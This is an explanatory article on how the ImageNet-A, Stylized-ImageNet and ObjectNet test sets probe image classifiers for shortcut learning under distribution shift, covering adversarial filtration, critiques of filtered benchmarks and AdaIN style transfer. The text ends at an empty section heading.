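# ImageNet-A, Stylized-ImageNet and ObjectNet: testing vision models on unfamiliar images, and what the tests cost to build

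## Why vision models are tested on unfamiliar images

ImageNet-A, Stylized-ImageNet and ObjectNet are three sets of images from 2018 and 2019, used to test programs that name the object in a picture. The pictures in each set show ordinary objects, such as dragonflies, cats or chairs, but differ in some systematic way from the photographs used to train the programs. A program that does well on familiar photographs and badly on these may have learned something other than what its developers wanted.

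The programs are image classifiers. An image classifier uses the colour values of a picture's pixels to compute a score for every class on a fixed list, and gives the class with the highest score as its answer. Developers supply many labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers in small steps until the correct classes tend to get the highest scores. This produces a rule that fits the photographs, but the developers do not choose which rule, and they usually cannot tell what it is from the numbers.

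ResNet-50, the reference model for both ImageNet-A and Stylized-ImageNet, is a convolutional classifier. Its layers pass small filters across the picture, each layer working on the output of the one before. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as the 50-layer member of a family of networks with 18 to 152 layers. Until then, adding layers beyond a certain point had made networks worse even on their own training photographs. In a ResNet, each small group of layers computes a correction F(x) to its input x and passes on F(x) + x, so the group can leave its input unchanged when no correction is useful. He and colleagues call the links that carry x past the layers "shortcut connections", which are different from the shortcuts that worry people who test vision models.

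### ImageNet and its accuracy scores

ImageNet is a database of labelled photographs, arranged by the categories of WordNet, a hierarchical dictionary of English. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), practitioners usually use "ImageNet" to mean the smaller classification dataset from the 2012 edition of an annual competition. That dataset has 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds, with 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation (50 per class) and 100,000 for testing. The organisers do not release the test labels, so researchers commonly report accuracy on the validation photographs, which some papers call the test set.

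ImageNet's organisers queried several image search engines with the name of each class. They widened the search by adding words from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and by translating the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, then looked at the candidate photographs next to a definition of the class and selected those that contained the object. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) shows that the search that found a photograph determined its label, and the workers decided only whether to keep it under that label.

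The resulting labels are good. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs by hand and found five errors. But Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) point out in *ObjectNet* that people upload the pictures they want to share, which leaves out many backgrounds, rotations and lighting conditions. For example, few people post a photograph of a chair lying on its side in a bathroom.

Two scores are in general use. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images whose correct class gets the classifier's highest score. Top-5 accuracy is the share whose correct class is among the five highest. In symbols, for N test images,

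top-k accuracy = (number of images whose correct class is among the k highest scores) / N.

The competition organisers allowed five guesses because each photograph has only one label, whatever else it contains. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, and a classifier cannot tell which one the label names. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.13% of the ImageNet validation photographs correctly with one guess (top-1) and 92.86% with five (top-5). Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1% and 0.5%. Russakovsky and colleagues found that both measures ranked the competition's entries in the same order.

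### Shortcuts

A high score of this kind does not show how the classifier reached its answers. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates this with photographs of cows run through Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. For cows on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" and "pasture", both with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow at the seaside, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", none of which names an animal. For a third picture, also at the water's edge, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

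This is probably because cows in photographs mostly stand on grass. A model that answers "cow" whenever it detects a green pasture is then right about as often as one that detects the animal, so training does not favor the second. The pasture is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training photographs but is not part of the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected many such failures under that name. It also includes surface texture, which is a less clear case because a cat's fur is part of the cat. The mistake there is to identify the whole animal by its texture, so that a cat-shaped outline with elephant skin is labeled an elephant.

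The main experiment of Beery and colleagues gives stronger evidence than a few cow pictures and one company's labelling service. They used photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement. Because the cameras don't move, the background at each one hardly changes. They trained a classifier on photographs from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on new photographs from those ten and from nine others in the same region with the same kinds of animals. The top-1 error was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still more than double that at familiar ones. The mix of species was similar in the two groups, so it probably does not explain the gap. It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the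 background alone, because the crops still include a little of the surroundings and the cameras differ in type and angle.

An ordinary test set would have missed this, because things that appear together in the training photographs also appear together in the test photographs. Machine learning researchers usually put all their photographs in one pool and split it at random into a training set and a test set. The ImageNet organisers instead gathered new photographs for testing, but they used the same procedure as before, so the result was much the same.

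Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 cow photographs show a pasture and that photographs of other classes never do. The rule "pasture means cow" then labels 95% of the cows correctly in training and about 95% in a test set from the same source, which looks like excellent recognition of cows. A larger test set from the same source would only measure that 95% more precisely.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues built a toy version of the problem by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: going by shape, going by position, and counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All three work equally well on new pictures with the same layout, so such pictures can't show which rule the network learned.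 When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had relied on position.

Relying on a shortcut is a different fault from overfitting, in which a classifier fits peculiarities of its training photographs and then fails on new ones of the same kind. An ordinary test set reveals overfitting but not shortcuts, because a shortcut also works on new photographs of the same kind.

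The case for testing on unfamiliar images is strong where a classifier will meet pictures its developers did not foresee, but weak where the pictures will always look like the training set. A shortcut may not even be an error if it suits the intended use. Relying on pasture to recognise cows works for a farmer whose cows never leave the field, and Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". People also recognise an object faster in its usual surroundings, but their recognition suffers much less than a model's when those surroundings are missing. They mostly expect a program that can recognise cows to recognise one on a beach.

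### Distribution shift

Statisticians describe the change from pasture to beach as a change of distribution. Write x for an image and y for its correct label. P(x) is then how often a given kind of image turns up, and P(y|x) is the relation of image to label, that is, how probable each label is once the image is given. In the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) the definition of covariate shift has two parts:

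P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), while P_train(y|x) = P_test(y|x).

The images change between training and testing, but the relation between image and label stays the same. A photograph of a cow on a beach should be labeled "cow" in both settings, even though such photographs are more common in one of them. In the discussion of the three image sets below, "distribution shift" means this kind of change unless stated otherwise.

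A classifier can fail even when the relation between image and label stays the same, because that relation depends on the whole image and a shortcut uses only part of it. Once the cows are on the beach and other objects are on the grass, the probability of "cow" given the entire image is unchanged, but the probability of "cow" given only that there is grass somewhere in the image can fall a long way. The relation between grass and cows that a classifier learned from its training photographs therefore doesn't hold in the new ones.

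The phrase "out-of-distribution" also has a second meaning, which causes confusion. Much of the literature that uses the phrase deals with objects of unknown classes. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) separates covariate shift from semantic shift, in which new classes appear and the model should make no prediction. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives an example of each: a system is shown its familiar classes at night, or it is shown a bicycle when bicycles were never among its classes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes the same distinction. Usage varies, however, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses "semantic shift" to mean a change in the relation between input and label.

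A good classifier should label a cow at night "cow", but it should give no label to an object outside its list, or at least report low confidence. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) published a test for each case in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. ImageNet-A contains difficult photographs of known classes. ImageNet-O contains 2,000 images of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a classifier does well on it by reporting low confidence. ObjectNet also includes unfamiliar classes, since 200 of its 313 are not in ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues therefore compare ImageNet-trained models on the 113 classes that the two sets share.

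### Three ways to make images unfamiliar

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues say that a useful test of this kind needs a clear shift from the training images, a well-defined right answer (white noise, for example, has none), and images that are hard for most current models. As models improve, the images become easier for them and the test becomes less useful.

For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded photographs and kept ones that a ResNet-50 got wrong. For Stylized-ImageNet, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues used a program to repaint every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting. For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues paid people to follow instructions for photographing objects at home.

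| | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the photographs | Websites including iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo | ImageNet itself | New photographs from paid workers' homes |
| What the makers do | Discard what a ResNet-50 recognises, then select by hand | Replace each picture's texture with the style of a random painting | Prescribe a random background, rotation and viewpoint |
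| Images | 7,500 | About 1.33 million | 50,000 |
| Classes | 200, all from ImageNet | 1,000, the same as ImageNet | 313, of which 113 are in ImageNet |
| Shortcut to remove | Any simple cue that is enough for a ResNet-50, such as a usual background | Surface texture | Usual background, pose and camera angle |

Stylized-ImageNet consists of altered ImageNet photographs, so nobody had to collect new images for it. It has one repainted picture for each image in ImageNet's training and validation sets, and anyone who has ImageNet can recreate it with the published code. People had to search through existing photographs to build ImageNet-A and take new ones to build ObjectNet.

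The three papers also report different measures of accuracy, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Hendrycks and colleagues report top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-A; Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues report top-5 accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet; and Barbu and colleagues report both for ObjectNet.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which adds 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five strengths. The damage makes a picture harder to make out but leaves the object in its usual surroundings, such as a cow in a pasture. ImageNet-A, Stylized-ImageNet and ObjectNet, by contrast, are each meant to remove a cue that a model could use instead of recognizing the object itself.

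## ImageNet-A: keeping the photographs a model gets wrong

To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues collected a large pool of labelled photographs, ran fixed classifiers on them and deleted every photograph the classifiers got right. They call this adversarial filtration. The term comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen or altered to make a model fail. Researchers mostly make these by changing a picture's pixels, often by amounts too small to notice. The photographs in ImageNet-A are unaltered images that people had uploaded for their own reasons, and they count as adversarial only because the researchers kept the ones the classifiers got wrong.

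The procedure aims to remove photographs that a model can classify using a shortcut. A ResNet-50 that relies on pastures to identify cows gets ordinary cow photographs right, so the procedure removes them. It keeps photographs where the cues the network learned from ImageNet don't lead to the right answer. But it can't separate photographs the network classified using a shortcut from those where it really recognised the animal, so it removes both.

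Hendrycks and colleagues used adversarial filtration to keep only the hardest examples, whereas earlier builders of language datasets had usually used it to drop only the easiest.

### Building the set

Hendrycks and colleagues started by choosing 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such that a mistake among the 200 would be a gross one. Taking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier reveals little about a classifier's faults, but taking a Persian cat for a candle is hard to excuse. They also left out several kinds of awkward class:

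- rare ones ("snow leopard")
- ones that have changed a lot since 2012 ("iPod")
- vague ones ("spiral")
- ones that usually form the backdrop of a picture ("valley")
- ones that tend to overlap, such as "honeycomb", "bee" and "bee house", of which they kept only "bee".

For each class, they then downloaded photographs that users had already labelled or tagged. Many of the animal photographs came from iNaturalist, a website where people post and identify wildlife, and other pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They needed a very large pool because filtering ImageNet's own test photographs would have left some classes empty after the first round.

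The filter consisted of two ResNet-50s, both trained on all of ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues trained one further on just the 200 classes and ignored the other's scores for the remaining 800. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph (in the usual version of this method, the four corners and the centre, plus a mirror image of each). A photograph stayed in the pool only if all twenty predictions were wrong.

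A second rule removed any photograph for which either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. This excluded near misses, which a slightly different network might well have classified correctly. The exclusion matters later, when we consider whether other models fail on the same photographs.

The networks made some mistakes much more often than others. They confused Persian cats and lynxes so often that this mix-up could have taken up a large part of the set. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore cut the pool to a shortlist in which each confusion appears at most 15 times.

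Graduate students made the final selection by hand over several months. They memorised the class list so that they would notice when a photograph contained a second class. Basart (2021), one of ImageNet-A's makers, explains in the dissertation *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* that a "high-quality" picture meant one with a single, recognisable instance of the class.

Hendrycks and colleagues give the numbers for one class, the dragonfly:

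| Step | Photographs left | Share of the previous step | Share of the download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 | | 100% |
| Filter with the two ResNet-50s | 8,925 | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| At most 15 photographs per confusion | 1,452 | 16.3% | 1.8% |
| Selection by hand | 80 | 5.5% | 0.1% |

About one in a thousand of the downloaded dragonfly photographs ended up in the set. The first step alone removed 89%, so the two networks recognised most dragonflies on iNaturalist, or at least came close, within twenty tries. No wrong answer could appear more than 15 times among the 1,452 photographs, so the networks must have mistaken dragonflies for at least 97 of the other 199 classes.

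The last step kept few images mostly because the students had limited time. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they could have selected hundreds more dragonfly images from the same shortlist.

The finished set has 7,500 photographs, or 37.5 per class on average. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students classify about 90% of them correctly. This is some evidence that the labels are right, but the estimate isn't firm, because the students had memorized the class list and belonged to the group that built the set.

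They also measured how far the photographs differ from ImageNet's, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, one runs an existing image network over both sets and records its internal features for each picture. With μ for the mean of those features and Σ for their covariance,

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Two sets whose features have the same mean and covariance get a distance of 0. ImageNet's validation and test sets are 0.99 apart, while ImageNet-A is 50.40 from the validation set and 50.25 from the test set. This confirms a large shift but doesn't identify its kind, because smaller objects, different websites and a different mix of classes would all raise the distance.

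Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O in a similar way. They kept pictures of objects that belonged to none of a ResNet-50's classes but that the model assigned to one of them with high confidence.

### The first results

On ordinary ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes, classifiers usually get at least 90% right with one guess. On ImageNet-A, a ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch and had not used for filtering got 2.17% right. DenseNet-121, a different convolutional design, got 2.16%. Random guessing among 200 classes would get 0.5%.

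They then tried to raise the score. One method was data augmentation, which alters the training pictures so that a network sees more variety. The table lists how each change to its training affected a ResNet-50's score.

| Change to the training of a ResNet-50 | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| None | 2.17% |
| Adversarial training (adds tiny, harmful pixel changes) | 1.68% |
| Training on stylized images | 2.30% |
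| AugMix (blends several altered versions of a picture) | 3.8% |
| Cutout (blanks out part of a picture) | 4.4% |
| MoEx (swaps feature statistics between pictures) | 5.5% |
| Mixup (blends two pictures and their labels) | 6.6% |
| CutMix (pastes part of one picture into another) | 7.3% |
| First training on Places365, a collection of scenes | 1.56% |
| First training on ImageNet-21K, about 14 million pictures | 11.41% |

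Training on stylized images, as in Stylized-ImageNet, raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points, though it greatly improves accuracy on ImageNet-C, whose images are corrupted by software. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a method can make a network robust to artificial changes without helping it on unfamiliar real photographs, which seems right, at least for ImageNet-A.

About ten times more training data brought 9.24 points. That was more than any augmentation managed, but small for the effort.

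Changes to the network itself did better. A ResNet-152, with three times as many layers as a ResNet-50, reached 6.05%. Res2Net, which rebuilds the blocks of a ResNet, reached 14.59% with 50 layers and 22.4% with 152. The best score, 28.2%, came from DeiT-base, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates them to each other without using convolutions. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore named better architectures as the most promising way forward. DeiT's score is not due to architecture alone, though, because its developers trained it with heavy augmentation, including Mixup, and Mixup alone had given a ResNet-50 about four points. Models trained on web images now score far higher than any of these.

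Hendrycks and colleagues also took the ResNet-50 that had scored 2.17%, trained it further on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the other 20%. Its accuracy stayed below 2% with one guess and below 5% with five. If the photographs had shared some simple peculiarity, such as a common type of background, the network should have learned it and improved, so the set probably contains many unrelated difficulties. But 80% of the set is only 6,000 pictures, or about 30 per class, and a network might need many more to learn anything useful about hard cases.

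### What the mistakes look like

Hendrycks and colleagues looked at tens of thousands of candidate photographs while building the set, and they describe several kinds of mistake.

A network sometimes applies a label too broadly. It labels metal objects "sundial" and thin lines radiating from a point "harvestman" (a long-legged relative of spiders). Other networks confused tricycles with bicycles and plain circles, and digital clocks with keyboards and calculators.

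Other mistakes depend on colour and texture. A ResNet-50 misclassified one photograph as a banana with high confidence, but classified it correctly after Hendrycks and colleagues changed the colours.

Networks also relied on background cues, the same kind of shortcut as recognizing a cow by its pasture. They linked wood with nails, snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys.

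Some predictions fit no pattern. Across several pictures of a swimming alligator, the predictions included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

Hendrycks and colleagues inferred most of these explanations by looking at wrong answers, sometimes with a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the prediction. The banana case is the only one in which they changed the suspected cause and checked whether the answer changed. Later researchers ran such tests on the role of the background, as described below.

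### How much of the gap comes from the selection

A model's score on ImageNet-A depends on how good the model is and also on how much its mistakes overlap with those of the two ResNet-50s that did the filtering. Write f for the filtering model and g for some other model. The accuracy of g on the filtered set is

P(g is right | f is wrong).

Model f scores zero on the filtered photographs by construction, but model g can score almost anything. Suppose the two models are equally accurate on an original pool of 1,000 photographs, each getting 900 right. The filter keeps the 100 that f got wrong. If g's mistakes are independent of f's, g will get about 90 of those 100 right, or about 90%. If g makes exactly the same mistakes as f, it will score 0%.

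The drop from 90% to 2% is therefore partly a result of how the photographs were chosen. A ResNet-50 fails on 98% of the photographs that remain after someone has removed nearly all the ones it classifies correctly. Its failure rate on all the wildlife photographs that people upload is lower, as the dragonfly numbers show.

A ResNet-50 that played no part in the filtering scored almost as low, at 2.17%, even though it was trained from different random starting values and so was a different network. The twenty attempts and the 15% rule help to explain this, because they removed the borderline photographs on which two training runs would be most likely to disagree.

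Hendrycks and colleagues have a good answer to the charge that they only measured the quirks of one network. If the photographs were hard only for ResNet-50, other designs should do much better, and at first they didn't. AlexNet, a network from 2012, got 1.77%, but that is weak evidence because AlexNet is a much worse classifier to begin with. DenseNet-121 is stronger evidence, since it has a different design and is about as accurate as a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, but did no better on ImageNet-A. A model whose mistakes were independent of ResNet-50's would do well on the 100 leftover photographs in the invented example, so DenseNet-121's mistakes must overlap heavily with those of a ResNet-50.

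The cause of the overlap is less clear. These networks all learned from the same ImageNet photographs, which could lead even very different designs to make the same mistakes.

Whether the photographs transfer also depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues use "transfer" when a second model also misclassifies photographs chosen because the first got them wrong. Basart's definition is strict and requires an unseen model to do about as badly as the filtering model. DenseNet-121 meets that standard. Res2Net-152, with 22.4% accuracy, and DeiT-base, with 28.2%, don't, although both are still far below the 90% that is normal on ordinary photographs. For newer designs, "partial transfer" would be a fairer description.

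Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) show the selection effect most clearly in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 existing models on many image sets and plotted each model's accuracy on ImageNet-A against its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. On most sets of unfamiliar photographs, accuracy rises somewhat and steadily as ordinary ImageNet accuracy rises. For ImageNet-A, the line bends sharply at the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a point they call a "knee". Models less accurate than that on the ordinary photographs score close to chance on ImageNet-A, but above it each extra percentage point of ordinary accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

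The position of the bend is hard to explain without the filtering. If the photographs were just generally hard, there would be no reason for progress to begin exactly at ResNet-50's level. A weaker model fails on them because it mostly fails wherever a ResNet-50 does. A stronger model recognises some photographs that a ResNet-50 can't, and the filter concentrated such photographs in the set, so a small advantage is greatly magnified.

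The steepness is partly an effect of the percentage scale. A model that goes from 92% to 93% accuracy removes an eighth of its remaining errors, so the gain is larger than it sounds. But the same is true when ordinary ImageNet accuracy is compared with accuracy on other collections of photographs, and there Taori and colleagues found a smaller initial drop followed by slow progress. They conclude that adversarial filtering doesn't necessarily produce a harder shift. Models can start with very low scores on a set and still catch up faster on it than on any other.

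They point to the same thing in language research. Swag was an adversarially filtered test in which a model had to choose a plausible continuation of a described situation. When it came out, the best model got 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later the language model BERT got 86%.

### Arguments over filtered test sets

Language-model researchers have debated this kind of test at greater length than vision researchers have. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) argues in favour of it and presents AFLite, a procedure that repeatedly removes examples simple models can easily predict. The paper applies AFLite to four datasets, including ImageNet, where the best accuracy was 20 points lower on the filtered version than on the full one. That drop proves little by itself, for the reasons just given. Models *trained* on the filtered examples also did better on separate out-of-distribution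 and adversarial tests, which is stronger evidence. This would be surprising if the filter had only collected examples that one model happens to get wrong, so filtering probably does remove some misleading cues.

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) accepts that filtering can remove examples with trivial giveaways, but objects that it also removes tests of every skill the filtering model already has, including skills the task requires. ImageNet-A has this gap, because it contains no dragonflies that either of the two ResNet-50s could recognise. A new model could lose the ability to recognise an ordinary dragonfly on a reed without its ImageNet-A score falling. Anyone using the set therefore also needs an ordinary ImageNet score, which researchers nearly always report.

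According to the same source, filtering tends to make a dataset less diverse because a model's failures cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues' limit of 15 photographs per confusion partly addresses this.

Another objection is that filtering may be unfair to some models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested AFLite on language tasks, using different models as the filter. Stronger filters lowered the scores of all models. On two of the datasets, they also narrowed the scores to between 35% and 45%, where a few examples can change the ranking. The results depended heavily on the choice of filter, and the filtered set could be unfairly hard for a model built on the same pretrained network as the filter.

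If that carries over to images, it weakens one of the first conclusions from ImageNet-A, that changing the architecture helps more than data augmentation. Hendrycks and colleagues tested augmentation on a ResNet-50, the same design they had used to select images that a model got wrong. The other architectures they tested may have been less affected by that selection. ImageNet-A therefore isn't a neutral test of the two approaches, though architectural changes could still be the better remedy, and the gains from adding layers to a ResNet are consistent with that.

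### Background and size

None of this establishes what makes the photographs difficult. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, suspected that the backgrounds were responsible. They compared ImageNet-A with ImageNet class by class and noticed that the objects in ImageNet-A were often much smaller in the frame, had more clutter around them, and appeared in unusual places. ImageNet's stingrays are mostly in water, for example, while some of ImageNet-A's are on the shore or in the air.

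They began by making heatmaps for 100 random photographs from the set, using a ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50. The model classified 6 of the 100 correctly. In about 70% of the mistakes, the region that drove the answer didn't overlap with the object. The model labeled one stingray a "volcano" because of its surroundings, and labeled a lynx on a wooden bridge a "park bench".

They then tested the idea with object detectors, which propose boxes around possible objects and then classify the contents of each box. A detector built on ResNet-50 got 10.23% on ImageNet-A. The plain classifier got 0.00%, or 3.91% when given larger pictures like the detector's. With ResNeXt-101, the detector got 22.31% and the classifier with larger pictures got 7.43%.

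In the most direct test, Li and colleagues had ten volunteers, rather than a detector, draw a box around the labelled object in every photograph. They then gave models only the contents of the box, enlarged to the usual input size.

| Model | Whole photograph | Cropped by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.81% | 29.42% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 34.80% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 49.29% |
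| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp training | 44.73% | 59.63% |

(EfficientNet-B7 is a larger and more accurate convolutional network, and AdvProp is a way of training it with adversarial examples as extra data.)

The volunteers removed 127 photographs, 1.7% of the set, either because a photograph showed several classes or because nobody could find the labelled object. One picture labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance, and in another the supposed cucumber slices were eyeshades. There were too few of these photographs to affect the results much.

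Cropping removes the background and also makes the object bigger. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues sorted the crops by size and fed them to the ResNet-50 at roughly the size the object had in the original picture. Accuracy rose from 0% to 16.94%, which they attribute mainly to the missing background. They attribute the further rise to 25.17% mainly to the larger object. Size matters most for the smallest objects. Among 868 photographs in which the object spanned between a sixteenth and an eighth of the frame, doubling the size of the input raised accuracy from 7.60% to 27.53%.

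The way the photographs were selected may inflate ResNet-50's gain. The set contains only photographs that this network got wrong, so its score starts at zero and almost any change to the picture can only raise it. Some of the 16.94 points could come from this, but probably not most of them. ResNeXt-101, which was not used in the filtering, gained 29 points from the same crops. ResNet-50 had also already failed on these photographs when tested with ten different crops, so a change of framing alone was nothing new. The background seems to have a real effect, though its exact size for ResNet-50 is uncertain.

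Whether this is a fault in the classifiers depends partly on what they are used for. A person can easily find a fox in a large field, and Li and colleagues agree that an ideal classifier should cope with unusual surroundings and small objects. They add that many practical systems use a separate component to locate objects, so the classifier only has to recognise what that component has found.

They made a new set, ImageNet-A-Plus, for that case. They dropped photographs with extremely small objects and those that a ResNet-50 could recognise after cropping, then cropped the rest so that the objects filled about as much of the frame as in ImageNet. This left 3,286 photographs. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp got 49.57% of them right, compared with 35.48% on the uncropped versions.

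They also tested four volunteers, who trained on 600 ImageNet pictures and then had to reach 90% on ordinary validation photographs. Two failed. The other two classified 600 pictures from ImageNet-A-Plus and got 79.5% and 76.7% right, and there were 47 pictures that neither of them recognised. Their scores are well above the models' but also well below the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for ImageNet-A. The two sets differ, and the second round of filtering may have left pictures that are harder for people too. But this measurement is the more careful one, because the two people had never seen the photographs before. It suggests that some of the pictures left after filtering are simply hard to see. Consistent with this, the models also did worst on the pictures that neither person recognised.

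### How far zooming in solves the set

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *ImageNet-Hard* that models do better on ImageNet-A when every photograph is enlarged and only the middle is kept. Unlike cropping by hand, this doesn't require anyone to know where the object is. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.09% to 14.58%. The accuracy of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, rose from 9.64% to 24.69%, about what some specially designed robust models had achieved.

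This works because the objects in ImageNet-A tend to be in the centre of the frame. Taesiri and colleagues divided each photograph into a three-by-three grid and let a ResNet-50 zoom in or out at each of the nine positions. Its accuracy was about 25 points higher at the centre than at the worst of the other eight. On ImageNet, and on two collections of drawings and other renditions, the difference was only 1 to 5 points. They warn that a model could improve on ImageNet-A just by learning to zoom to the middle, and its developers might think it had become better at recognising objects in unusual forms.

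They also tested how well a network could do with a perfect choice of zoom. They made 324 versions of each photograph, one for each combination of 36 scales and the nine positions, and counted the photograph as solved if the network classified at least one version correctly. By this measure, a ResNet-50 solves 66.68% of ImageNet-A.

Guessing would score higher than 66.68%. A program that named a different class on each try would get through all 200 classes before the 324th try and score 100%. Even a program that guessed at random each time, repeats included, would name the right class at least once for about 80% of the photographs. The 66.68% therefore isn't evidence that the network recognises two thirds of the objects when it is shown them properly.

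The result with fewer tries is more useful. With the 36 most helpful zoom settings, the ResNet-50 solved 55.68% of the photographs, against 18% for guessing 36 different classes, so good framing clearly matters for many of them. The figure is still optimistic, because Taesiri and colleagues chose the settings by checking which ones had led to correct answers. A photograph also counts as solved if any of its 36 versions gets a correct answer, and in actual use nothing would show which answer that was.

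To test how well a network does without help finding a good view of the object, Taesiri and colleagues used MEMO, which briefly retrains the network on altered copies of each test picture so that its answers for the copies become more confident and consistent. With 16 random zooms as the copies, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 0.00% to 1.31%. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with MoEx and CutMix rose from 7.97% to 13.61%. So a good view exists for many of these photographs, but finding it without help is a large part of the difficulty.

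Framing doesn't explain all the errors, either. The ResNet-50 misclassified a third of the photographs in all 324 versions. The share was 3.2% for ordinary ImageNet photographs, even though a lucky guess is less likely with 1,000 possible classes. Taesiri and colleagues infer that a model needs better features as well as a better view to recognise these objects.

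## Stylized-ImageNet: repainting every photograph

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet with a program that keeps the layout of a photograph but gives it the surface appearance of a painting. A ring-tailed lemur keeps its outline, pose and label, but its fur may turn into thick brushstrokes or flat patches of colour.

The program picked each painting at random, regardless of what the photograph showed, so the new texture carries no information about the class. Grey wrinkled skin is good evidence of an elephant in ordinary photographs, but in Stylized-ImageNet a teapot is as likely as an elephant to have any given texture.

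### How style transfer works

Style transfer redraws one image, the content image, with the colours and textures of another, the style image. In the original neural version, which Gatys and colleagues published in 2016, a program adjusts a picture's pixels over hundreds of rounds until a trained network's features for the picture resemble those of the content image in layout and those of the style image in overall statistics. Huang and Belongie's *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017) replaced this search with a single calculation, called AdaIN.

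Huang and Belongie start with the first layers of VGG-19, an image classifier that is already trained and stays fixed. These layers turn a picture into several hundred grids of numbers, called channels. Each channel responds to one kind of pattern, such as a certain brushstroke, and each number in it gives the pattern's strength at one place in the picture. A channel's mean shows how strongly the pattern is present overall, and its standard deviation shows how much that strength varies from place to place. Huang and Belongie treat the means and standard deviations of all the channels as the picture's style.

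For content features x and style features y, AdaIN computes in each channel

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y),

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation over all positions. It subtracts the content's mean, divides by the content's standard deviation, multiplies by the style's standard deviation and adds the style's mean.

Suppose that in one channel the photograph has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the painting has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. A place where the photograph's value is 3 lies one deviation above its mean, since (3 − 2)/1 = 1, so its new value is one deviation above the painting's mean, or 1 × 3 + 5 = 8. A place with the value 1 lies one deviation below the mean and becomes 2. The place with the stronger response still has the stronger response, which is why the image keeps its layout.

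A blending coefficient α sets how much of this change to apply:

new features = (1 − α) · x + α · AdaIN(x, y).

With α = 0.5, the value in the example would become 5.5 instead of 8. Geirhos and colleagues used α = 1.0, which applies the full change.

The result is still a stack of feature grids, so a second network, the decoder, turns it back into an image. Huang and Belongie trained the decoder on roughly 80,000 photographs and as many paintings. They fed its output back into VGG-19 and penalised the decoder if the output's features differed from those AdaIN had produced, or if their means and standard deviations at four layers differed from the painting's.

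### Repainting ImageNet

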